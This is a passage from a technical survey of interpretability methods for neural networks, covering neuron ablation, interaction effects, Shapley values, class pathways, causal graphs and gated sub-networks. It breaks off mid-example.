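Ablating one neuron at a time separates interchangeable neurons from jointly required ones in this simple example, but it stops working when the damage is partial. If ablating either A or B alone lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, the network may need both neurons for the same pictures or each for different pictures. Ablating both would lower accuracy by 30 points in the first case and 60 in the second.

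The interaction term equals the sum of the two single losses minus the joint loss. A negative term, where the joint loss is greater than the sum, points to redundancy, and a positive term points to joint requirement. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the same signs and call positive interactions "synergy".

Other researchers use the words the opposite way. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, compares the joint effect of removing attention heads (components that move information between words) and selected neurons with the sum of the separate effects. In its one clear result, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum, which the paper interprets as redundancy. By the definitions above, it would suggest that the heads and neurons depend on each other. A shortfall can also arise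 because a network that has already failed can't get much worse. The paper cautions that this is a single measurement without replication.

Scores based on activations also miss joint effects, as two examples from Amjad and colleagues show. In the first, two neurons always have identical activations. Both can have high mutual information with the class, although one would be enough if the outgoing weights were adjusted. In the second, a picture belongs to the first of two classes if exactly one of two neurons is on, and to the second otherwise. Each neuron alone may have zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it completely.

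### Joint damage in trained networks

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of neurons in a small network trained on MNIST. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and an accuracy of 94.6%. They first removed the 20 neurons of the first hidden layer one at a time. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy the most, by 44.5 percentage points, and the network then failed on most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing neuron 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the greatest loss on the 1s. Four of the neurons had little effect when removed individually.

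Removing two neurons together could reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, and this excess was largest for neurons 4 and 16. The network still recognised more than half of all 6s after losing either neuron 12 or neuron 19, but misclassified those same 6s after losing both. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the 5s by 5.16 points, while the gains from removing each alone added up to 3.59 points.

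Meyes and colleagues conclude that some pairs of neurons represent the same features redundantly. Their results do show joint effects, but losing more accuracy when both neurons are removed than the sum of their separate losses doesn't prove that they detect the same thing, because a classifier's answer changes only when a wrong class overtakes the right one. For example, the right class might lead by 3 points, with neurons A and B each contributing 2 points to the lead. Without either neuron, the lead is 1 and the answer is still right. Without both, it is −1 and the answer is wrong. A and B look interchangeable if we count right answers, but their effects on the lead add up, and they may respond to different features.

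It's also unclear how common such pairs are. Meyes and colleagues describe a few notable ones among the layer's 190 possible pairs, all from a single trained network, and give no average.

Larger groups of neurons also show redundancy. In a fully connected network for CIFAR-10, Amjad and colleagues ranked the 500 neurons of the fourth hidden layer by their information scores. About 100 of the high-ranking neurons were enough for full performance, but about 250 had to be removed to disable the network. The previous layer, with 250 neurons, had little redundancy. About 70 of its neurons were active, and the network still worked when only those 70 were kept but failed when they were removed.

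After measuring how much removing one neuron reduced accuracy on each class, Zhou and colleagues removed neurons in sequence. For each kind of place the network classified, they first removed the neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer whose removal reduced accuracy on that class the most. After each removal, they searched again for the most damaging neuron among those left. This is a greedy search, which picks the best next step without considering later ones. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same numbers of random neurons had almost no effect.

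A class therefore depends heavily on a few neurons in that layer, but the experiment doesn't show how those neurons work together. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the loss from removing neurons together with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. They also don't mention checking the chosen neurons on separate pictures, so some of the loss may come from choosing neurons that looked important by chance.

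Greedy search can capture some joint effects, because it chooses each neuron with the earlier ones already removed. But it can miss a pair of perfectly interchangeable neurons. Removing either one alone does no damage, so the search may select neither and never test the effect of removing both.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this problem by measuring each neuron in many different sub-networks. They remove a convolutional filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of pictures, and they don't retrain the network afterwards. For a network of n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is:

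φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the other neurons, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The formula averages the neuron's contribution over all sub-networks of each size, then averages the results over all sizes.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the network's performance among its neurons that satisfies three conditions. A neuron that doesn't change the performance of any sub-network it joins receives zero. Two neurons with the same effect in every sub-network receive equal values. When performance is the sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for each measure.

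An exact calculation would require testing every subset of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the Shapley values by sampling. They put all the filters in a random order, remove them one by one, and record how much each removal lowers performance. They estimate a filter's Shapley value by averaging the drop from its removal over many random orders.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed. The first, early truncation, stops a sequence of removals once accuracy falls below a threshold and counts the remaining filters' contributions as zero. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters trained on ImageNet, removing a random 10% of the filters destroys performance, so truncation avoids more than 90% of the measurements in each sequence.

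The other shortcut is a multi-armed bandit, named after the problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues to sample only the filters whose intervals include the cut-off for the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network that Ghorbani and Zou trained to classify faces by gender, the bandit needed 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling used, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. The full calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

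Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. With the top 30 removed, the network did no better than guessing, whereas a ranking by conductance required about twice as many removals to reach that point. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the Shapley value, because Ghorbani and Zou averaged conductance over only 100 pictures, following its original implementation, and tested both rankings with the same kind of removal that defines the Shapley value.

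V can also be performance on one class. Ghorbani and Zou measured the share of a class's pictures that the network recognises, using 25 pictures to calculate the values and another 25 to test them. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy (more than 3,400 filters) and ranked the rest. In the four classes they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters for a class severely reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact.

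For carousels, removing ten filters chosen by Shapley value cut accuracy to 20%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, compared with 64% and 40% for filters chosen by conductance. Each test picture counts for 4 percentage points, so 8% means two carousels were classified correctly. In all four classes, removing filters by Shapley ranking also did more damage than removing them by single-ablation ranking. This is some evidence that it helps to measure neurons in many sub-networks.

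Some of the chosen filters make sense for their class. One zebra filter responds to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responds to dumbbell shapes, and another responds to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. But these lists only partly explain how the network recognises a class, because Ghorbani and Zou excluded the filters that matter most to overall accuracy. These include the shared early filters on which the class-specific ones probably depend. The exclusion also helps to explain why overall accuracy stayed largely intact.

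### What one number per neuron leaves out

The Shapley value takes interactions into account but doesn't record them. Ghorbani and Zou's proof shows why. They rewrite the network's performance as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of neurons. The term for A alone is V(A) − V(none), and the term for the pair is the interaction term given earlier. The Shapley value divides each group's term equally among the group's members.

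If two neurons are interchangeable, each receives 1 for its own term plus half of the −1 interaction, for a score of 1/2. If both are required, each receives 0 for its own term plus half of the +1 interaction, which is also 1/2. The interaction affects both scores but can't be recovered from them. For Inception-v3, the method condenses a separate term for every group of filters into 17,216 numbers, which rank the filters but don't identify which ones can replace each other or which ones work only together.

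In a large network, the values can also be much lower for interchangeable neurons than for jointly required ones. In a simplified example, filters are removed in random order, and the network works normally until 10% are gone, then fails completely. Filters A and B together account for a small part of its accuracy. If they are jointly required, A gets the credit when it is removed before both B and the collapse, which happens in 9.5% of orders. If they are interchangeable, A gets the credit only when it is removed after B but before the collapse, which happens in 0.5% of orders. A's value is therefore 19 times smaller when the filters are interchangeable, even though the pair is equally important in both cases.

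Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages filters to depend less on each other. The Shapley values were closer to zero than in the original network, and removing the highest-ranked filters did less damage, presumably because the filters were more redundant. A useful filter can therefore have a low value if other filters can substitute for it. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed the network's performance.

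Aghilar and colleagues preserve more of this information by giving each component three numbers. They measure how much performance improves when they add the component to different sets of other components:

- uniqueness = the smallest improvement in any set
- redundancy = the improvement when the component is alone, minus the smallest improvement
- synergy = the largest improvement in any set, minus the improvement when the component is alone

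In the two-neuron example, the three numbers are 0, 1 and 0 for an interchangeable neuron, and 0, 0 and 1 for a jointly required one. They distinguish the two cases without a score for each pair, but they don't show which other neurons a neuron is interchangeable with or jointly required with. Aghilar and colleagues use additional pair scores for that.

### The cost of measuring interactions

Inception-v3's 17,216 filters form about 148 million pairs. Once the single ablations are done, each pair needs one more measurement, with both filters removed. Ghorbani and Zou's calculation used about 45 million measurements, each on a batch of 128 images. At the same speed, measuring every pair on one batch would take their 100 machines about three days.

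But 128 pictures can't cover 1,000 classes, and most interactions are probably too small to detect in such a sample. Testing every pair on the 25,000 pictures that Ghorbani and Zou set aside for their overall scores would take about a year and a half. There are also about 850 billion groups of three, and measuring every possible subset is impossible because the number of subsets has 5,183 digits.

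A complete set of pair measurements could still miss larger groups. If a task needs A, B and C together, the interaction between A and B is +1 when C is present and 0 when C is absent. Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result for a function of three inputs whose output depends on whether an odd number of them are on. For this function, standard pair scores either are zero or spread the three-way effect over the pairs, making it look like several separate interactions. Aghilar and colleagues could measure every combination in one experiment because it involved only ten attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model, and ten heads have 1,024 subsets.

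An approach that takes less computation is to test each component twice, once by removing it from a working network and once by restoring it to a network in which the other relevant components are disabled. If neurons are interchangeable, removing one has no effect, but restoring one repairs the network. When neurons are jointly required, the network breaks if one is removed, and restoring only one does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this contrast, with backup attention heads in language models as an example of interchangeable components.

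Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this contrast to sort connections. They classify connections that appear important only under removal as jointly required, those that appear important only under restoration as interchangeable, and those that appear important under both as making separate contributions. Running both tests takes roughly twice the work of running one, but far less than testing every combination. Their analysis assumes that the component receiving the connections feeds directly into the output. The two tests also need equally strict cut-offs, because a mismatch can put connections that contribute separately in the wrong category.

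Restoring a component also requires a suitable starting point. In a network as fragile as Inception-v3, restoring one filter after removing all the others would achieve nothing. Language-model researchers usually run the whole model on an altered text instead, and replace one component's activation with its value from the original text.

Other researchers estimate which components are synergistic and test them as a group. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), disabling the most synergistic components first changed the outputs of four open language models more than disabling components in random order. This result links synergy with importance, but a ranking of components doesn't show which ones depend on each other.

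Neurons are needed together especially often along a path, where a neuron in one layer has an effect only through neurons in the next. If the path has no substitute, breaking it at any point causes the same loss, so every neuron on it gets the same high score. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), which reports ablations of neurons in three small image classifiers, acknowledges that the damage from removing one neuron doesn't show whether the neuron is important by itself or belongs to an important path that its removal disrupts.

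## Building a class pathway from activations and connections

Alqahtani's 2023 method tries to identify a pathway, which scores for single neurons don't provide. It selects the important neurons in every layer and then the connections that contribute most to each of them.

### Alqahtani's algorithm

The method takes a fully connected network that has finished training. To find the pathway of the digit 5, for example, it would work as follows:

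1. Feed pictures of 5 through the network and record every neuron's activation. For neuron j and picture x, this is t_j(x) = σ(b_j + Σ w_pj × t_p(x)), where σ is the non-linear function, b_j the bias and w_pj the weight from neuron p in the previous layer.
2. Make a histogram of each neuron's values, which shows how often its activation was low, moderate or high.
3. Cluster the histograms into three groups, called High, Medium and Low.
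4. Keep the High neurons, by giving them a 1 in the layer's mask and all others a 0.
5. For each connection into a kept neuron, calculate its influence on each picture, which is w_pj × t_p(x).
6. Choose each neuron's most important connections by a majority vote over the pictures.

A histogram contains more information than an average. A neuron with an activation of 2 on every picture has the same average as one that alternates between 0 and 4, but their histograms differ. Alqahtani doesn't fully specify the procedure. He refers to histograms of neurons in one place and of connections in another, and doesn't state outright that the recordings come from one class at a time. They presumably do, because no other step would make the result specific to a class.

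The vote comes from earlier work on shrinking networks. *Neuron-based Network Pruning Based on Majority Voting*, by Alqahtani, Xie and colleagues, counts each picture as a vote for the neurons with the largest activations in a layer, then keeps a fixed share of the layer's neurons, starting with those that have the most votes. "Majority" is a loose term, since a neuron can stay in the network without votes from most of the pictures. The 2023 method applies the same rule to connections.

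### Three connections into one neuron

Suppose that a neuron has three incoming connections, A, B and C, and a bias of zero. On one picture, the values are:

| Connection | Weight | Previous neuron's activation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

Connection A has by far the largest weight but the least influence, because its input neuron is almost inactive. Connection C has the smallest weight but raises the receiving neuron's activation the most. Ranking the connections by weight alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for this picture.

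The sign of the influence matters too. B and C cancel out, leaving the neuron's activation at 0.09. If we rank influences by their signed value, as the original voting rule does with activations, B comes last. Keeping only A and C would raise the neuron's activation to 0.49, more than five times its normal level. Ranking by absolute size would keep B, but the method would also have to record the sign to distinguish connections that suppress the neuron from those that excite it.

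The vote introduces a further choice. Here are the influences on the first picture and two more, with each picture voting for its largest value:

| Picture | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0.40 | C |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.30 | C |
| Average | 0.39 | −0.23 | 0.27 | |

C wins by two votes to one, although A has the greater average influence. The vote counts how often a connection comes first, regardless of the margin. Voting prevents a few unusual pictures from deciding the result, but it can discard a connection that matters only for a minority of the class's pictures.

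Real classes contain such minorities. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) grouped pictures by the activation pattern they produced in each of two layers of an MNIST classifier, then counted how many pictures went from each group in the earlier layer to each group in the later one. Four of these routes covered 97.3% of the training pictures of 0, and the largest covered only 27%. Each route matched a different style of handwriting, and they started in different groups in the earlier layer but ended in the same group in the later one. A single pathway chosen by vote could omit connections that only one style needs.

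An older method, from *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019), avoids this problem. It also multiplies weights by activations, but it starts at the output neuron of the predicted class. It keeps the fewest connections whose influences add up to a chosen share of that neuron's value, such as half. The neurons at the other end of those connections join the path, and the calculation repeats for each of them until it reaches the input. The path for a class is the union of the paths for individual pictures, so it contains every connection selected for at least one correctly classified training picture of that class.

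In the example above, this rule would select C, A and C in turn, so the union would include A and C but still omit B, the inhibitory connection. Unions also grow as pictures are added. When Qiu and colleagues set the share at half and merged the paths of all training pictures from all classes, the union contained 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and 41.7% of those in Inception-v4, a large ImageNet classifier.

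Alqahtani's use of weight times activation was therefore not new in 2023, but the order of selection was different. Qiu and colleagues add a neuron to the path because it contributes to the output through neurons already on the path, whereas Alqahtani first selects active neurons and then looks at their connections.

### Whether active neurons are the right ones

Neither high activity nor class selectivity guarantees that a neuron affects the output. A neuron may even be very active on pictures of a 5 while mostly raising the network's score for 3.

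Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared activity with a score based on the output. They used the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, which has 4,096 neurons, and five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Their score is the gradient of the class's output with respect to a neuron, averaged over pictures of the class. For each class, they kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative scores, set the rest of the layer to zero, and measured recall, the share of the class's pictures that the network still recognised. They then repeated the experiment with neurons chosen by average activation:

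| Class | Whole layer | Neurons chosen by gradient | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

Recall can exceed that of the whole layer because removing neurons also removes evidence for rival classes. Leino and colleagues report results for the number of neurons that gave each method its best recall, so the absolute figures may be inflated, but both methods had this advantage. The methods differed most when few neurons were kept. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the whole layer when chosen by gradient, whereas at least half were needed when chosen by activation. Sub-networks that kept close to 1% of the neurons, chosen by activation, recognised no pictures of the class in any case tested.

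Choosing neurons by activity worked better in the pruning study by Alqahtani and colleagues. They kept 70% of the neurons in each hidden layer of an MNIST classifier. Accuracy was 98.68% when they chose the neurons by vote, 97.98% by average activation and 85.32% at random. In a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 68.28%, 64.75% and 21.39%. The vote identified neurons that the network could do without. But this test covered all classes together and kept most of the neurons, which is much easier than isolating the few that one class needs.

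Another weakness of Alqahtani's class method is that no step compares one class with another. Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 5 on every digit, and another has an activation of 2 on pictures of the digit 5 and 0 on everything else. The first is more likely to be placed in the High group, and would be placed there for all ten digits. Subtracting each neuron's average activation on the other classes, or using the class selectivity index, would favour the second neuron. Yu and colleagues deal with shared neurons by looking for class-specific filters only in the upper layers, where they found that average activations varied more between classes.

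### The tests on digits and clothes

Alqahtani tested the method on an autoencoder and on a classifier trained on MNIST. The autoencoder, which he trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, learns to reproduce its input picture and has no class scores.

In the autoencoder, he first set the pathway for one class to zero, then fed in a picture of that class, one of a different class and one of random noise. With the pathway for 5 removed, the network could no longer reproduce a 5 but still produced a good copy of a 7. This suggests that the removed neurons mattered more for the 5 than for the 7, at least in the examples shown.

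Next, Alqahtani reversed the test by setting the pathway to one and everything else to zero. Whatever picture he fed in, the network produced a picture of the pathway's class. He treats this as evidence that the method found the class's pathway.

If he literally fixed the activations at one and zero, the output had to be the same for every input, because the hidden neurons no longer depended on the input. In the three-pixel network from the first section, fixing h1 at 1 and h2 at 0 gives "top" a score of 2 and "bottom" a score of 0, so the network always answers "top", even for a picture lit at the bottom. In a deeper network with every hidden layer fixed this way, only the last hidden layer affects the output, because each layer's fixed values replace whatever the previous layer sends. The result then provides no evidence about the earlier neurons or the connections between hidden layers.

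The constant output looked like the right class, which the setup did not guarantee. The pattern of ones in the last hidden layer must therefore resemble the pattern that normally produces that digit. This result concerns how the autoencoder draws a 5, and it doesn't show that the pathway can recognise one.

"Set to one" could also mean multiplying the pathway's activations by one, which leaves them unchanged. The output could then depend on the picture. In the three-pixel network, if h1 is multiplied by 1 and h2 by 0, the network can still output "bottom" for a picture lit at the bottom. If Alqahtani used such a mask, getting the same class from every input would be a real finding. It would also be a strange one, because a recognition pathway should respond differently to a 5 and to random noise.

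Alqahtani removed each digit's pathway from the classifier in turn and reports no effect on the other classes. With the pathway for 6 removed, the network classified most 6s as 8s. He attributes this to the similar lower halves of the two digits and takes it as a sign that the method had found the patterns belonging to 6.

The similarity between 6 and 8 plausibly explains why the network chose 8, but the mistake is weak evidence about how the pathway works. When a classifier loses its evidence for the right answer, it picks the class with the next-highest score, which for many 6s may well be 8. Deleting the output neuron for 6 would produce the same mistakes and leave the scores of the other nine digits unchanged. If the removed pathway included that neuron, the clean separation between classes would largely result from deleting it. A stronger test would leave the output layer intact and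 remove only the hidden part of the pathway.

Other classes were not damaged, which would be surprising if the pathways contained many neurons that are active for every digit. In the small MNIST network that Meyes and colleagues studied, removing a single neuron disrupted four digits. Qiu and colleagues found that the paths of two digits in LeNet shared about half of their combined connections. Alqahtani's network may have had enough spare neurons to compensate, or its pathways may have been small.

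These explanations are hard to choose between because Alqahtani's account of the experiments gives no accuracy figures or pathway sizes, and presents the autoencoder results as example pictures. He also doesn't compare the pathways with random ones. The random noise in his tests was an input picture, which is a different control. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer would show how much damage any removal of that size causes. The pruning study included such a comparison, and removing even a random 30% of the neurons in each layer lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

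### Following single pixels through the network

Another way to include connections is to start from the input. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) trace how each pixel spreads through VGG-16. They define a pathway as the union of paths from one pixel to one feature map (channel), so each pixel has one pathway for each feature map in a layer.

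The method reuses the trained filters, rotated by 180 degrees, to spread a pixel's value forward from layer to layer. Two masks, taken from the network's normal run on the picture, block the routes that the ReLUs and pooling layers closed. Pooling layers shrink a feature map by summarising small patches of it. A third, optional mask restricts the pathways to the feature maps that matter most for classification. The method needs no training. For each picture, it produces a list of 5,696 numbers, one for every feature map in the 13 convolutional and five pooling layers. Each number is the share of the picture's area whose strongest pathways lead to that map.

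Lyu and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 83% accuracy, and on MNIST, where it reached 98%. In the few pictures they display, the ten strongest pathways in each layer led mostly to the ten most important maps. As they acknowledge, the method itself produces part of this agreement, because the pathways use the classifier's own filters. In a separate comparison of 60 CIFAR-10 pictures, six from each class, the lists differed between classes by more than chance would explain (F = 2.98, against a threshold of 2.08).

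The calculation also adds 1 to every weight before multiplying. In the three-connection example, B's weight of −0.4 would become 0.6, so an inhibitory connection would appear to strengthen the pathway. Unlike weight times activation, the intensities therefore don't measure how much each connection contributes to a neuron's activation.

Similar pathways are also not a reliable sign of the same classification. Lyu and colleagues experimented with adversarial pictures, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. They formed 400 groups, each with an original picture, an altered copy that the network assigned to another class, and a genuine picture of that other class. The altered copy's list differed more from the genuine picture's list than the original's did, even though the network put the altered copy and the genuine picture in the same class. The researchers also didn't remove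 any pathways to see whether the answer changed, so their results show where information from a pixel can go, but don't establish what the network's answer depends on.

### Building a causal graph by cutting connections

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, do measure dependence on the way to a class pathway. They start at the output neuron for a class and go backwards. For each neuron in the layer before, they cut its connections to the current targets, leave all other weights alone, and record the change in the class's score over many pictures:

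effect = score with the connections cut − score with them intact

A statistical test with a 5% threshold then sorts the neurons. If cutting a neuron's connections significantly lowers the score, the neuron is necessary and becomes one of the targets for the next step back. If cutting them significantly raises the score, the neuron is a distraction for this class. The rest are neutral. The necessary neurons and their connections form the class's causal graph.

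In the earlier conductance example, for a picture with pixel brightnesses 1, 3 and 1, h1 added 6 to the three-pixel network's "top" score and h2 subtracted 3, so h1 is necessary for this picture and h2 is a distraction. With h1 as the target, cutting the connections from the top, middle and bottom pixels changes the score by −2, −6 and +2, so the graph would include the top and middle pixels and exclude the bottom one.

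Cutting a connection can give a different result from multiplying weight by activation. In the earlier example, C had an influence of 0.40 on a neuron with an activation of 0.09. Without C, the sum becomes −0.31 and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the activation falls by only 0.09. Cutting A has the same effect, although A's influence was less than a quarter of C's. The causal method accounts for such non-linear steps, both in the next neuron and in every layer up to the class score.

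Like any test of one neuron at a time, this one can miss interchangeable neurons. A 5% threshold also lets some neurons pass by chance, about 26 in a layer of 512 neurons with no real effects.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on LeNet with MNIST and on four larger networks with ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them. Between 98% and 100% of the neurons appeared in every run, so the choice of intervention matters little. These runs don't show whether a different set of pictures or a retrained network would give the same graph.

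To check the graphs, they ranked the necessary neurons for ten ImageNet classes and removed the top ones in each layer. Accuracy on the class dropped sharply in all four networks before 20% of the necessary neurons were removed, most clearly in ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. This is better evidence than a few example pictures, and it comes from much larger networks than Alqahtani's. But the main results include no random removals for comparison. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing a random 10% of filters was enough to destroy Inception-v3's performance, so a steep drop alone doesn't show that the graph contains the right neurons. The results also don't include the effect of these removals on other classes.

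A second experiment removed some of the distracting neurons' weights. This improved accuracy on the chosen class and corrected some wrong predictions without any retraining, which supports the direction of the measured effects. However, raising the chosen class's score may also make the network assign pictures from other classes to it.

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extract the connections relevant to each of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories.

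### What connections add to a list of neurons

Connections show how the neurons on a list work together. A list may include a circle detector and several curve detectors, but only the connections show that the network builds circles from curves. Khakzar and colleagues give this as an example of what pathways have revealed.

Analysing connections also separates the roles of a single neuron. Ablating h1 in the three-pixel network changes both class scores, and the network then misclassifies the picture with brightness 3, 1, 0. Cutting only the connection from h1 to "top" reduces the "top" score from 8 to 0, but the "bottom" score stays at −3, so the answer is still right. Cutting only the connection from h1 to "bottom" doesn't change the answer either. Either connection is therefore enough to keep the answer right for this picture, which a single score for h1 wouldn't show.

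A pathway that ends at one class's output can also miss connections that affect the network's answer. In this example, the connection from h1 to "bottom" helps the network answer "top", but a pathway traced back from the "top" score leaves it out. Leino and colleagues avoid this problem for neuron scores by measuring influence on the difference between two classes' outputs. For VGG-16's choice between "sports car" and "convertible", the most influential channel in one of the middle layers responded to the region around the car's hard top.

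None of the experiments by Alqahtani or by Ahmad and colleagues isolates the benefit of choosing connections. That would require keeping the same neurons and comparing the selected connections with an equal number of other connections between those neurons. If the network recognised the class equally well with either set, the list of neurons would be enough to predict its behaviour on that class.

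## Finding a sub-network by optimising gates

The methods in the previous section select neurons or connections by a rule and test the selection afterwards. Another approach tests the selection during the search. It attaches an adjustable gate to every channel, then turns down as many gates as possible while keeping the network's output the same.

### Distillation Guided Routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, call their version of this approach Distillation Guided Routing. It finds a pathway for one picture at a time. Each channel's gate, λ, multiplies its activations, and the method looks for the gates that solve this problem:

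minimise −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ × Σ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives to class i, and qᵢ is the probability that the gated network gives it. The first sum, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the two networks agree. Training one network to copy another's output is called distillation, hence the method's name. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss for every open gate, and γ sets its strength (0.05 in the experiments). The loss doesn't use the picture's true label, so if the intact network mistakes a wolf for a husky, the gates have to preserve that mistake.

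For each picture, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact network and record its probabilities.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Calculate how the objective changes with each gate, and move all the gates a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Reset any negative gate to zero, because a negative gate would reverse the sign of the channel's activations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 30 steps.
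6. Of the steps at which the network's top answer matched the original, keep the gates with the lowest objective. If there were none, set all gates back to 1.

Gates can rise as high as 10, so the remaining channels can compensate for those removed. The pathway consists of the channels whose gates end above zero.

In the three-pixel network, the picture with brightness 3, 1, 0 gives h1 an activation of 4 and leaves h2 off. The gate on h2 has no effect on the scores, so only the penalty acts on it. With the step size and momentum that Wang and colleagues used, that gate reaches zero on step 29, just before the limit. The objective is lowest when the gate on h1 is about 0.54, which gives "top" a probability of 99.6%, compared with 99.998% in the intact network. Only h1 contributes to the answer, yet its gate is well below 1 because part of its activation is enough. The size of a gate is therefore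 an imperfect measure of importance, although Wang and colleagues use it to rank channels.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. On average, 13.5% of the channels, or about 570 of 4,224, kept an open gate. Top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network ranks the right class first, stayed at 70.79%, but step 6 guarantees that. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which it ranks the right class in the top five, fell slightly, from 89.99% to 88.54%. The method kept 22.4% of the channels in AlexNet and 12.0% of the block outputs in ResNet-50.

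Two simpler methods, which repeatedly removed the weakest 2% of weights or channels until the network's answer changed, had to keep about 89% of VGG-16. The gates had an advantage in this comparison because only they could rescale the remaining channels, and because their optimiser could recover after passing through a wrong answer, whereas the simpler methods stopped at the first one.

Wang and colleagues also removed pathway channels from the otherwise intact VGG-16. Removing the 1% with the largest gates, about six channels per picture, reduced top-1 accuracy by 33.8 percentage points. Removing the whole pathway reduced it almost to zero. They report no comparison with random channels, but removing six at random would probably do far less damage, since Ghorbani and Zou removed 20 random filters from Inception-v3 without any effect. The loss is larger than it would be if the same six channels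 were removed for every picture, because each picture loses the channels chosen to support its own answer.

### Comparing the gates of different pictures

For VGG-16, a picture's gates form a vector of 4,224 numbers, which researchers can compare with the vectors of other pictures. Wang and colleagues grouped the validation pictures by their gates, one layer at a time, and found that the groups matched the ImageNet classes better in deeper layers.

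Within a class, the complete vectors separated different kinds of picture. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group mostly showed the fish from the side, another showed squatting anglers holding their catch, and a third contained awkward cases, including a rotated photograph. This resembles the separate routes İrsoy and Alpaydın found for different ways of writing a 0, and is another reason to doubt that one pathway can represent a whole class.

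To check these groupings, Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers pictures from 100 classes, grouped either by the gates or by the network's last pooling layer. The workers judged the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons and the pooling-layer groups more consistent in 22%. The gates also did slightly better than an earlier gating method, the Feedback Network (38% against 35%), even though that method needs about 13 million gates.

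The gates also help to detect adversarial pictures. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat until the network classified it as a car wheel. The altered picture's gates resembled those of the original photograph in the early layers and those of real car wheels in the deeper layers. When the target class was "tiger cat" instead, the original and target gates overlapped too much to show a clear change.

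This convergence partly follows from the method, because the gates have to reproduce the network's new answer and the deepest layers are closest to that answer. Lyu and colleagues found no such convergence in their pixel pathways, which don't depend on the answer in this way.

Even so, the mismatch between early and deep layers is useful for detecting altered pictures. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to tell altered pictures from genuine ones by their gate vectors, using one to ten pictures per class. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.92 for VGG-16, 0.91 to 0.93 for ResNet-50 and only 0.72 to 0.78 for AlexNet. All the altered pictures came from one standard attack that was not designed to fool the detectors, so these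 figures don't show how well the detectors would resist an attacker who knew about them.

### The same output by a different route

Khakzar and colleagues object to seeking the smallest group of neurons that gives the same response as the whole network, a goal they call the pruning objective. They argue that a group can meet this goal without containing the neurons that the network actually used.

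The argument starts from inactive neurons. In a ReLU network, a positive activation indicates that some feature is present, and zero that it is missing. Setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. But removing other neurons can switch it on, for example if one of them was suppressing it. The sub-network may then rely on a neuron that was inactive in the original response.

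Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 2 on some picture, and that the rest of the network is:

- C = ReLU(2A)
- D = ReLU(3A − 4B)
- output = B + C + D

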